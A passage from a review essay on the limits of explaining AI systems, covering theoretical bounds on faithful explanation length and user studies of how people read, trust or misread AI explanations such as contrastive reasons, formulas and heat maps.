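Rao also defines a curve like the one in Pinkard and Waller. For each permitted error δ, κ(δ) is the complexity of the simplest explanation with error at most δ. κ(δ) never increases as δ increases, because any explanation that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. At δ = 0, it equals the complexity of the system.

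The complexity gap theorem covers every system and every explanation of this kind, but it guarantees only one wrong output. For the robot, that is one situation in 256. For a chatbot, it might be the response to a meaningless string that nobody will ever type. Rao derives a minimum error from the theorem, but the proof applies only to the largest error on any input. The average error can still be arbitrarily close to zero.

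Some of Rao's stronger claims about particular kinds of system go too far. One is that if a system's table of yes-or-no outputs is completely random, almost any explanation shorter than the table is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. But someone could explain a robot with a random table by listing 200 of the 256 entries and guessing the other 56, and they would expect only 28 errors, or 11%. Rao's proof does work for large tables if the explanation is no longer than about 18% of the table, so nobody can write a good one-page summary of ten pages of random answers.

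Rao shows that when a system's output changes smoothly with its inputs, the length needed to explain it to a given accuracy grows at most exponentially with the number of inputs. The minimum length Rao states for all such systems can't hold in general, because a system that doubles its first input and ignores the other 999 is smooth and can be fully explained in one short sentence.

Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error all at once, and suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain contradictory demands. The theorem supports this only if "negligible" means no error on any input. Article 13 requires much less, since a bank can interpret a credit program's output without being able to predict it for every conceivable applicant. Rao's practical advice is sounder: a law that requires explanations should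 state how much error it tolerates, for which inputs and for what purpose.

### How long must a faithful explanation of a language model be?

Rao's theorem doesn't cover how well the system performs. Suzuki and Wang include performance, and argue that four things can't all be true at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand it. They can't define "understandable" mathematically, so they use length instead, reasoning that nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read.

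They call an explanation "completely faithful" if a program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the system works. It could describe an entirely different mechanism and still qualify, as long as the outputs always matched. The same is true of Rao's theorem.

To measure performance, Suzuki and Wang use perplexity, which is one divided by the probability that the AI gave to the right output. The logarithm of perplexity is a number of bits and measures how much the right output surprised the AI. An AI that gave the right output a probability of 1/8 has a log perplexity of 3 bits. Leaving out a constant and some small logarithmic terms, the theorem is:

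E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[length of explanation] ≥ E[C(Y|X)]

X is the input, Y is the right output, Q(Y|X) is the probability the AI assigns to that output, and E is the average over the environment. C(Y|X) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output given the input.

The proof uses the explanation as a codebook. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation knows the probability of every output, so they can give likely outputs short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The code for the right output then takes about −log Q(Y|X) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct the output, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that produces it.

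This is correct, but the right-hand side is the complexity of a single output. One way to produce an output is to print it, so its complexity can't be much greater than its length. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than one output.

The hospital robot's output is one bit, so the theorem requires practically nothing, even though a complete account of the robot may take up to 256 bits. A 500-word answer from a chatbot is roughly 20,000 bits before any compression, so the theorem could require, at most, an explanation about as long as the answer, which takes two minutes to read. The 56 billion bits of parameters are one faithful explanation, but they are nearly three million times longer than the answer, which is far too long for people. The theorem doesn't rule out a much shorter faithful explanation.

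In practice the theorem often requires even less, because surprise counts towards the total. Suppose an AI has to predict 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The sequence is about as complex as 1,000 bits can be, and the best possible AI gives every toss a probability of one half. Its surprise is then 1,000 bits, which satisfies the theorem however short the explanation is. "Heads and tails are equally likely every time" is completely faithful and takes a second to read. Much of the complexity of a chatbot's answer may be of this kind, since there are many good ways to word an answer and a good model can't predict which one a person would have chosen.

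Suzuki and Wang are aware of this. They prove that the complexity of the output can exceed the unavoidable surprise by any amount, but their example is an environment in which the right output is always the same long, patternless string. If an AI recites a fixed, patternless 1,000-digit code, it is fairly obvious that any faithful explanation of it has to contain the code.

The theorem can set far too low a minimum for the length of an explanation. For example, an invented directory service stores a million random ten-digit phone numbers and gives one number per question. Each number takes about 33 bits, so the theorem's minimum is at most about 33 bits. But by the same kind of counting used for the robot's exceptions, a faithful explanation of the whole service has to contain the entire directory, or about 33 million bits. A one-million-bit explanation has room for only about 30,000 of the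 numbers. Language models probably resemble the directory in this respect, because they store many facts that nobody could work out from other facts.

Suzuki and Wang mention that treating the numbers inside the network as part of its output is one way to raise the minimum. This makes the output enormous, and may make its complexity enormous too. But the explanation would then have to reproduce all those numbers, which users don't ask for.

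They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. This is reasonable advice for large language models, but the best support for it is that nobody has managed to write a short program that matches one. They make a similar point, noting that text generation was not good enough until large models arrived, and they call it a hypothesis that calculation can't confirm. They don't establish how much faithfulness a short explanation has to lose, which matters more to users than whether it can be perfect.

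### What is lost on the way to the user

More of an explanation can be lost when the user interprets it, as in Sakai and Nagai's account of a robot's owner who decodes a message wrongly.

Information theory puts a limit on what the user can end up with. The mutual information between two things, written I(A;B), is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. Let S be the system, E the explanation and U what the user ends up believing. If the user learns about the system only through the explanation, then:

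I(S;U) ≤ I(S;E)

The data-processing inequality means that readers cannot learn more about the system from rereading an explanation, or thinking hard about it, than the explanation contains.

Suppose a nurse knows that a new robot stops for exactly one of its eight sensors, and all eight seem equally likely to her. She needs 3 bits of information to identify the sensor. She learns from the manual only that it is one of the four at the front, which halves the possibilities and so gives her 1 bit. However carefully she studies the manual, four candidates remain. If a colleague reads it to her on a noisy ward, and she mishears "front" as "rear" or the reverse one time in ten, she gets only about 0.53 bits on average.

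Prior knowledge changes this because the explanation is no longer the user's only source of information about the system. A technician may already know that this manufacturer always uses either sensor 2, at the front, or sensor 6, at the rear. The word "front" gives him the same 1 bit as it gives the nurse, but for him that is enough to identify sensor 2. Some messages are useful only to people with prior knowledge. "It uses the same sensor as your last robot" identifies the sensor for an owner who knows which one that robot used, but gives a stranger no information about which sensor it is.

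In such cases, the inequality still holds for what the explanation adds to the user's existing knowledge. So a very short explanation can be enough for an expert, and an explanation tailored to what a user doesn't know can lose less. For the same reason, a designer can't judge from the text alone how much an explanation will convey.

The inequality counts bits regardless of what they are about. Pinkard and Waller explain that information theory considers only the probabilities of the possible messages, not their content. But one bit about whether the robot stops for people is more useful to the nurse than a hundred bits about how it behaves while charging.

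### Can explanation fail between honest and capable parties?

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) describe a different obstacle in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*. Two people may have everything they need for a successful explanation and still run out of time before they find the right place to start.

They give the example of an engineer who has to explain a diagnostic program to a doctor. The program is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The doctor is familiar with seeking second opinions, which would be a good starting point for the explanation. But the engineer doesn't realise this and starts with the mathematics, and the consultation ends before either of them sees the connection.

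In their mathematical model, the explainer's knowledge is a network of N concepts, of which the listener shares K. The explainer tries one concept after another until one turns out to be shared, and can then build a path from it to whatever needs explaining. Both sides are honest and gain equally from success. Nothing gets lost in communication, and the listener accepts any path, however long. The expected number of attempts is:

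N / (K + 1)

With 300 concepts, of which 10 are shared, this comes to about 27 attempts. With 30 shared concepts it falls to about 10, and with one it rises to 150. People who already share many concepts with the explainer therefore learn much faster than people who share few.

Each attempt also takes time. If the two sides expect to share 10 concepts out of 300, the first attempt has about a 1 in 30 chance of success. If success would be worth an hour to them, the attempt is worth two minutes. If the attempt takes three minutes, they are better off not starting, even though ten good starting points exist.

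They may also start and then give up. Each failure suggests that they share fewer concepts than they thought, which makes another attempt look less worthwhile. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 300 concepts and an expected overlap of 10. When the two sides were unsure how large the overlap was, the expected benefit of another attempt fell from the start. When they were more confident, it rose at first, because each failure left fewer concepts to try, and fell only later. Explainers who are more confident about the size of the overlap therefore keep trying for longer and are more likely to succeed.

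Truong and colleagues conclude that users of complex AI will often have to choose between rejecting a useful output and trusting it without understanding it. They don't expect better explanation techniques to remove this problem. They want AI systems to earn trust through independent checks and a track record, as calculators did. Rozario and Čevora make a similar case for testing.

The conditions in the model are less ideal than they look, because the explainer picks concepts blindly and learns from each failure only that this one concept isn't shared. A real engineer would start with things that doctors usually know, or ask the doctor questions, which a chatbot can also do. One question about someone's job or training can rule out half the candidates, and if every question did so, about eight would single out one concept among 300.

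The model also predicts that the most knowledgeable explainers find it hardest to explain things, but only because it holds the overlap fixed while their knowledge grows. A language model trained on a huge range of human writing has far more knowledge than any user, but its overlap with each user is also far larger. If N and K both double, the expected number of attempts hardly changes. This model of explanation shows convincingly that attempts to explain can fail even when everyone is honest and competent, but not that such failure is inevitable or even common.

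### When a short explanation can be exact

Rao's theorem is about explaining everything a system does, but users often ask about a single decision, which can have a short and exact explanation even if the system is huge. In the decision tree with 4,096 end points, for example, the twelve answers that lead to a result explain it completely. Rao also proves that, for a given length, the best explanation of a system's behaviour around one input is at least as accurate as the best explanation of its behaviour everywhere.

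*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applies the trade-off between length and error to single decisions. The researchers look for the smallest set of inputs that determines the result. To test a set, they keep its values fixed, replace all the other inputs with random ones and measure the average change in the output. The size of the set is the length of the explanation, and the average change is its distortion.

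Suppose the robot with the wet-floor clause has just stopped for a trolley. If the front sensor stays on and the other seven take random values, the robot stops every time, so "something was in front" is an exact explanation that uses one reading out of eight. When the robot goes instead, an exact explanation needs two readings. With only "nothing in front" fixed, it goes in 112 of the 128 possible situations, or 87.5%. Adding "and the lid was closed" brings this to 100%.

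Finding the smallest set can be extremely difficult. Eight sensors allow only 256 sets, which a computer can check quickly, but an image of 784 pixels allows about 10²³⁶. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no fast method can guarantee a result much better than listing every input, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A short explanation may therefore exist even if no one can find it. This proof concerns only the hardest cases, however. In tests on two collections of images, Macdonald and colleagues' approximate method did better than established ones, especially when the explanation had to be short.

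An exact explanation of one decision also leaves out all the others. A nurse who is told that the robot stopped because something was in front of it knows exactly why it stopped that time, but not that it will also stop when the floor is wet, its lid is open and its load is unbalanced. The explanation is enough if she only wanted to know about the trolley, but not if she plans to rely on the robot tomorrow.

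These limits don't apply to small systems, because a complete description of them is already short. Two sentences describe everything the robot with the wet-floor clause does, and SCHUFA's points table gives its whole formula. Experiments with small transparent agents are useful because if people still misunderstand a system after getting a complete account of it, compression can't be the reason.

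## What happens when people are shown a system's full reasoning?

Researchers have built agents nearly as simple as the hospital robot and tested their explanations on people. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents software that can give either every reason for an action or only the reasons that settle one particular choice. Both answers are faithful because the software takes them from the same plan that the agent follows. If people respond to them differently, the cause isn't a difference in faithfulness.

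### An agent that fetches coffee

A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent is a program that chooses its actions by checking its goals and plans against what it has recorded about the world. Engineers can draw everything such an agent might do as a tree. In Winikoff's example, the goal at the top is to get coffee, and there are three ways to do it. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, and the agent needs a staff card to get it, either its own or a colleague's. Ann's office has decent free coffee, but only if Ann is in. The shop sells good coffee.

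Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available and the agent has money for the shop. Someone asks why it fetched its own card. The software starts at that action, works its way up to the top of the tree and collects reasons as it goes. Desires are the goals that the action served. Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative. Valuings are preferences between options that were all available. The full answer has six reasons:

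| Reason for fetching its own card | Type | Needed to explain "why not a colleague's card?" |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

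Two reasons are enough to answer why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's. Either card would have got it kitchen coffee, so Ann's absence and the price of shop coffee can't explain the choice between them. The software therefore leaves out the reasons that apply to both cards and gives only those that distinguish them. This is a contrastive explanation, an answer to "why this rather than that?"

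Contrastive explanations also stay short as agents get more complicated. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the full answer with the contrastive one for each action. Once the full answer had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive answer hardly got any longer.

### Pancakes and a rescue drone

Winikoff then ran an online survey about two imaginary machines, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants read three scenarios about each machine and, depending on their group, got a full explanation of what it did, a contrastive one or none. In one scenario, the robot mixes the batter by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and doesn't have a mixer. The contrastive explanation is just that it doesn't have a mixer.

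The survey drew 161 responses, and Winikoff analysed 104 of them, about 35 per group. He removed 30 people who failed an attention check, for instance by agreeing that autonomous systems should be made out of cheese. He also removed 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust didn't match, which is a slight weakness because trust was one of the main things he wanted to measure.

People who got contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than people who got full ones. On a five-point scale, their median trust was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With no explanation, it was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. With full explanations, it was 3.0 for one machine and 3.17 for the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which. In the discussion, Winikoff writes that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but that difference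 was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

There is somewhat better evidence that full explanations made people doubt that the machines had acted as they should. Winikoff asked after each scenario whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people given a full explanation were significantly less likely to think so than people given none. The p-values were 0.010 and 0.012, but a strict correction for testing six scenarios would require a value below about 0.008, so I wouldn't base a design rule on this result.

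Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. This doesn't fit the scenarios very well, because the two in which confidence dropped had full explanations of four reasons each, while the longest, with about seven reasons, had no significant effect. The wording may have mattered more. In one of those two scenarios, participants read that the drone had accepted a request to guide a responder but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. Its full explanation included the statement that it had "not received any new requests", which could easily puzzle someone who had just read about a request.

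Oddly, these are also the two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation when they later saw both versions side by side. The contrastive versions had left out what people most needed. The drone's didn't mention the low battery. In the other scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and gave "I have a spatula" as its reason. That explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air, but few people would have wondered about that. Participants preferred the contrastive version in two other scenarios and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

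Both machines behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the extra trust was justified. But the survey didn't test whether a contrastive explanation would also raise trust in a machine that was making a mistake.

### A price formula in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model that sometimes made mistakes. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

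The two-feature formula, which adds up $350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot and a fixed amount, is about as transparent as a model can get. People who saw it guessed what the model would predict better than any other group. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions. Yet people who saw the two-feature formula followed the predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with its formula hidden, even though in the first experiment they reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

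To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers made up a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added its usual $350,000 for each bathroom, which made its price far too high. People who could see a formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though anyone looking at the two-feature formula could have worked out what had gone wrong. The second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

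In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and a visible formula made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistake. In the fourth, participants who saw the formula again corrected the mistake less well, but this effect disappeared among those who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula had probably overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the strange layout.

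The formula in the fourth experiment contained only two weights and a constant, so it seems unlikely to have overloaded people. More likely, it drew their attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from the number of bedrooms, which it didn't use. People who got both the formula and the warning had the most to read, and they did about as well as people who got only the warning.

The researchers could easily use the formula to find mistakes. They chose the apartment with three bathrooms because the weights showed that the model would overprice it. The formula therefore helped experts who were looking for a weakness, but not people who just wanted to estimate a price.

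### A game-playing agent with everything on screen

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 students with no training in AI to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted which object the agent would attack, and then saw what it did. One group also saw heat maps of the parts of the game that most affected the agent's calculations. Another saw bars showing the points the agent expected to gain or lose from each option. A third group, called "Everything", saw both, and a control group saw neither.

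At the end, the students described how the agent made its decisions, and the Everything group did this significantly better than the control group. The bars also revealed a fault in the agent, which predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side in situations where it would never do so. Only eight students noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

The Everything group was worse at predicting the agent's decisions. At three of the 14 decisions, it had the lowest accuracy of any group and the control group had the highest. At one of these, a control student considered only which enemy had the lowest health and correctly predicted that the agent would attack it. A student in the Everything group tried to weigh the agent's health, which objects were enemies and how healthy those enemies were, and picked the wrong target. Students in this group also ran out of time 17 times, compared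 with 10 for all the other groups combined.

The experiment shows that people can give a better account of how an agent works and still fail to predict its next move. Three decisions out of 14 are too few to show that the extra information made people worse at predicting the agent in general. At another decision, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, and the Everything students who got it right seem to have combined the bars with the maps. At four easy decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.

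### Agreement and the feeling of being in charge

More recent trials have examined how detailed reasons affect people's own judgement. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide which job candidates to hire. In the second half of the experiment, participants had information about how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and they knew that the AI lacked it. They made a first decision alone and a final one after seeing the AI's recommendation.

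In the second half, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 81.3% with one line of reasoning and 81.7% with three, so the two extra lines made almost no difference. Knowing about personality improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but only by 15.0 points with three lines of it. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning made people rely less on their own knowledge. Some of the gap may instead exist because agreeing with the AI was a good strategy in the first half, which may have given people who saw its reasoning a higher starting point.

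Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their participants judged a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates below follow from the figures in the paper:

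| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing a model's full reasoning helped people recognise correct answers and made them only slightly more likely to accept wrong ones. These results are more favourable than the paper's description of reasoning traces as "persuasive but not informative". However, the full reasoning didn't help participants catch mistakes, and they rated it among the least helpful explanations for understanding how the model had reached its answer. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few percentage points don't mean much.

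Detailed reasons may also make people feel that a decision is less their own. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 students, mainly in business, a series of workplace decisions with AI recommendations. One group got a brief statement with each recommendation, and the other got six to eight bullet points of reasoning. The students rated their agreement with statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision". The average rating was 3.84 out of 5 with the brief statement and 3.73 with the bullet points.

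The effect is small. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one with the brief statement would report more autonomy only about 55% of the time. The difference was significant in two of the six scenarios for which the paper gives results, and the groups did not differ on the final questions about working with AI. Margondai and colleagues call the paradox "robust", which overstates the result. They also found that students who scored high on openness to experience felt slightly more autonomy with the bullet points, but they checked so many traits and subgroups that this finding needs a separate test.

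A lower score isn't obviously bad, either. A student who goes along with eight reasons supplied by an AI has arguably done less of the deciding, and may be reporting this accurately.

### When fuller explanations helped

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013). They built a program that recommended songs and explained its choices on paper sheets. They varied the explanations' soundness, meaning how truthfully each part describes the program, and their completeness, meaning how much of the program they cover. The soundest version described the actual method, which combined 100 decision trees. The least sound version replaced that method with a rule about a single feature of the song, such as its loudness.

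In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people given the soundest and most complete explanations of a program had three of the four best scores for understanding it, while most people given a medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. People also had fairly high trust in the fullest explanations. Those given complete but oversimplified explanations trusted them least, and one of them couldn't understand why the program kept going back to loudness and ignoring everything else.

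People given a sound but incomplete explanation, which described the 100 trees accurately but covered little of the rest of the program, had some of the worst scores. They seem to have spent their effort on the difficult sheet about the trees and neglected the others. This fits the apartment experiments, in which an accurate formula may have kept people from looking at the bedrooms.

There were only 17 participants, four or five per version, so one unusually keen person could have changed the results. But later studies also give fuller explanations some support. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people rated a richer explanation of a robot's movements as more complete than a plainer one. They also tended to rate it as more detailed and the robot as more dependable, but these differences were no longer significant after correction for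 multiple comparisons. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) examined explanations of what would have to change for a different result. Completeness helped predict people's satisfaction with these explanations, while complexity had little relation to it.

### Why the results differ

The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. Fuller explanations did best when people had to describe a system or rate an explanation, and worse when they had to catch a mistake. Kulesza and colleagues scored understanding by counting correct statements about the program and subtracting incorrect ones. This method favours people who have read more about the program, although the group with the fullest explanations also made very few incorrect statements in the final questionnaire. In Anderson and colleagues' study, the same students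 did well on one measure but badly on another for some decisions.

Trust scores are especially hard to interpret because a higher score can be good or bad. Winikoff's participants were right to trust machines that did nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues' participants agreed more with an AI that they knew was missing important information. Researchers who only ask people how much they trust a system can't tell these cases apart.

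*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring how much people relied on a system, not how much they said they trusted it. Only one type of explanation increased reliance compared with no explanation, and only when people could see all the information about the case. This type gave a range of values that would have changed the result, whereas another version gave a single value.

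Time and motivation matter too. Kulesza and colleagues' participants spent up to two hours with a researcher who asked them after every song why they thought the program had chosen it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid online workers a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, regardless of how accurate their estimates were. It's not surprising that Kulesza and colleagues' participants got more out of a long explanation. But time and motivation can't account for everything, because Chen and colleagues paid people for correct decisions, and Anderson and colleagues' students had at least eight minutes for each decision.

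Length alone matters less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between short and long reasoning, and Winikoff's longest explanations weren't the ones that lowered confidence. Layout can make the same amount of text easier or harder to use. In *Less or More* (2025), 30 participants complained that explanations had too much text and were hard to read, mainly when the text was one unbroken block.

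Whether an explanation contains what the person needs for the task seems to matter more than whether it shows the system's full reasoning. A physician treating a patient, for example, mostly needs to know about that patient. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) cites a study of physicians by Wanner and colleagues that is consistent with this. Explanations of a whole model took a lot of effort and led to 55% performance, while explanations of individual cases took little effort and led to 81–87%.

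The quality of a contrastive explanation depends on how well the system guesses which alternative the person is wondering about. "I don't have a mixer" works because most people would expect a robot to use one. "I have a spatula" is just as short and true, but it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff proposes letting users name the alternative themselves, so that the software doesn't have to guess.

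## How do users miss, misread or wrongly believe an explanation?

An explanation can contain exactly what its user needs and still fail. The user may overlook it, misread it, believe it when it is false or reject it when it is true.

A single film review can illustrate all these failures. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives this invented example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The reviewer liked the film, but a program labels the review negative because it has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. If the word were "Hawaii" instead, the label would be positive.

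Suppose an editor at a film website checks these labels before they go online. The program explains each label with a heat map, which shades the words that mattered in red, darker for those that mattered more. A faithful heat map would shade "Iran", while one that shaded "disappointed" would be plausible but unfaithful.

### Explanations that nobody looks at

The editor may read the label, click "confirm" and never look at the shading. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough idea of how common this is. With an AI's help, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Afterwards, they described how they had used the AI. In 22% of 409 descriptions, people said they had mostly ignored the AI. Of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them. Many of the other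 58% may have used them without mentioning it.

The effort people make also depends on the setting. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave two groups the same explanations of an AI's loan predictions. People on a video call with a moderator studied them for 9.8 minutes on average, while online workers on their own spent 3.8. The online workers had already looked at the predictions without explanations, which may account for part of the gap. But most people who use software at work are like the online workers, in that nobody is watching them and they have other things to do.

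Users sometimes misread an explanation because of its format. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed people text shaded to indicate how important each word had been to a program, and asked them to rate that importance. Some treated very pale shading as no shading. One gave a full stop the lowest possible rating because it had "no color code around it".

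Highlighting that people notice can make them miss the text around it. Of the participants in Bansal and colleagues' study who mentioned using the explanations, 27% of those with beer reviews and 32% of those with book reviews said the highlighting helped them read faster. That saves time if the highlighted words are typical of the review. But if a review starts with praise and ends with a complaint, and only the start is highlighted, a hurried reader may miss the complaint. Similarly, an editor who looks straight at "disappointed" may skip the next four words, which show that the reviewer wanted more of the film.

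### Reading human reasons into highlighted words

Suppose the editor does look and sees "disappointed" in red. She will probably assume that the program noticed the reviewer's disappointment and therefore called the review negative, because a person who marked the word in red would have meant that. Jacovi and Goldberg call this habit of explaining behaviour by beliefs and intentions "social attribution". People apply it to almost anything that seems to act. In a 1944 experiment, participants attributed emotions and intentions to simple moving shapes.

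Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two ways of reading highlighted words. A reader can take them as a summary, made before the decision and containing everything it rests on, or as evidence, picked out afterwards to support it. An editor who takes "disappointed" as a summary will conclude that "Iran" played no part, but if she takes it as evidence, she should allow that other words may have mattered too.

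Jacovi and Goldberg examined programs with two components. The first selects some words, and the second receives only those words and assigns the label. Researchers had accepted the highlighting as faithful because the second component provably received nothing else. But the first component can effectively determine the label through its selection. In the film review, "Iran" leads the first component towards "negative", so it passes on "disappointed", and the second component outputs "negative". The editor knows which word the second component received, but still misunderstands why the review was labelled negative.

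The positions of the highlighted words, rather than the words themselves, may carry the information. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another program to guess the decisions from only these positions. On one set of film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, it was right 69% of the time for one highlighting method and 54% for another. This doesn't prove that the original programs encoded their decisions in the positions, but nothing in their design prevented it, and no ordinary user would think of it.

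The proposed remedy reverses the order. The program first decides from the full text, then looks for a few words that lead to the same decision on their own. People can then safely read the highlighting as evidence, but this guarantees fairly little. If the program would also label the single word "disappointed" negative, that word passes the check, and the editor still doesn't find out about "Iran".

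Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, worked out in more detail what people add to an explanation. They draw on psychological research into how people ordinarily explain one another's actions. People look for what someone believed or wanted, what in the world led to that belief or wish, and any outside causes that had nothing to do with the person's mind. They also compare what happened with something that could have happened instead. The paper's example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. The film review shows how much less a heat map provides:

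| What people look for | The car crash | The film review with "Iran" shaded |
|---|---|---|
| What led to the belief | Dirt on the camera | The word "Iran" |
| The belief or wish | The car took a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign | Missing |
| Outside causes | A bump that the car couldn't detect | Missing |
| The alternative | With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly | Missing |

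People fill gaps in an explanation from their own experience. The editor might guess that the program associates political films with gloom, that it reacts to the name of the country, or that it has learned to mark down history documentaries. These guesses lead to different predictions about an Iranian comedy or a documentary about Rome. The paper also gives the example of a restaurant review, "Best Mexican I've ever had!", with "Mexican" marked as important. Readers can't tell whether the program is responding to a nationality or a type of food.

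Jacovi and colleagues recommend that explanations supply the missing parts and that users be able to ask further questions when the system does something unexpected. They count an explanation as effective if the user's understanding doesn't run into contradictions. This standard is reasonable for someone who sees many similar cases, but the editor might not get another review about Iran for months. The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't test how often people fill gaps wrongly.

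*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) separates the evidence that comes out of a model, such as the shading, from a person's interpretation of it, and treats the interpretation as a hypothesis to test. The editor could test her interpretation in a few seconds by changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" and running the program again.

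### Why some words look more important than others

Even people who don't speculate about reasons can misjudge the shading. In Schuff and colleagues' main study, 50 online workers each saw 150 sentences from English reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers had shaded the words at random, which let them separate the effect of the shading from the effects of the words.

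The shade influenced the ratings by far the most, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. They were lower in long sentences and rose gradually during the session. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than mildly positive ones, which suggests that people were partly rating how important the word was to them.

In the film review, "history" would tend to look more important than "Iran" in the same shade of red, because it has seven letters instead of four. "Disappointed" would also tend to look more important because its meaning is negative. Readers may therefore slightly underestimate the importance of "Iran", even when the heat map shades it faithfully.

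Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 English speakers and shading calculated from a real model. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Positive or negative meaning affected them in the original study but not in the third, and the German study didn't test for it.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found the effect of word length again, using Wikipedia sentences and 100 new participants. It also found that people's rating of a word's importance depends on the shading of the words next to it. For example, how important "York" looks can depend on how dark "New" is. Some neighbouring words moved the rating towards their own shade and others moved it away, and the pattern differed between random shading and shading from a real model.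 The researchers claim only to have shown that such effects exist.

These distortions matter most when two words have similar shades and the user needs to know which counted for more. They are fairly easy to fix, at least partly. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bar charts, word length stopped affecting the ratings. Better AI wouldn't help, since the effect appeared even when no AI had produced the shading.

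### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

The editor may also understand what the shading is supposed to mean and believe it when she shouldn't. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for an experiment that shows how this affects decisions. They chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It was right on 84% of the 50 reviews and 65% of the 20 law school questions. Earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was much better than its users, so anything that made people agree with it more also made them more accurate.

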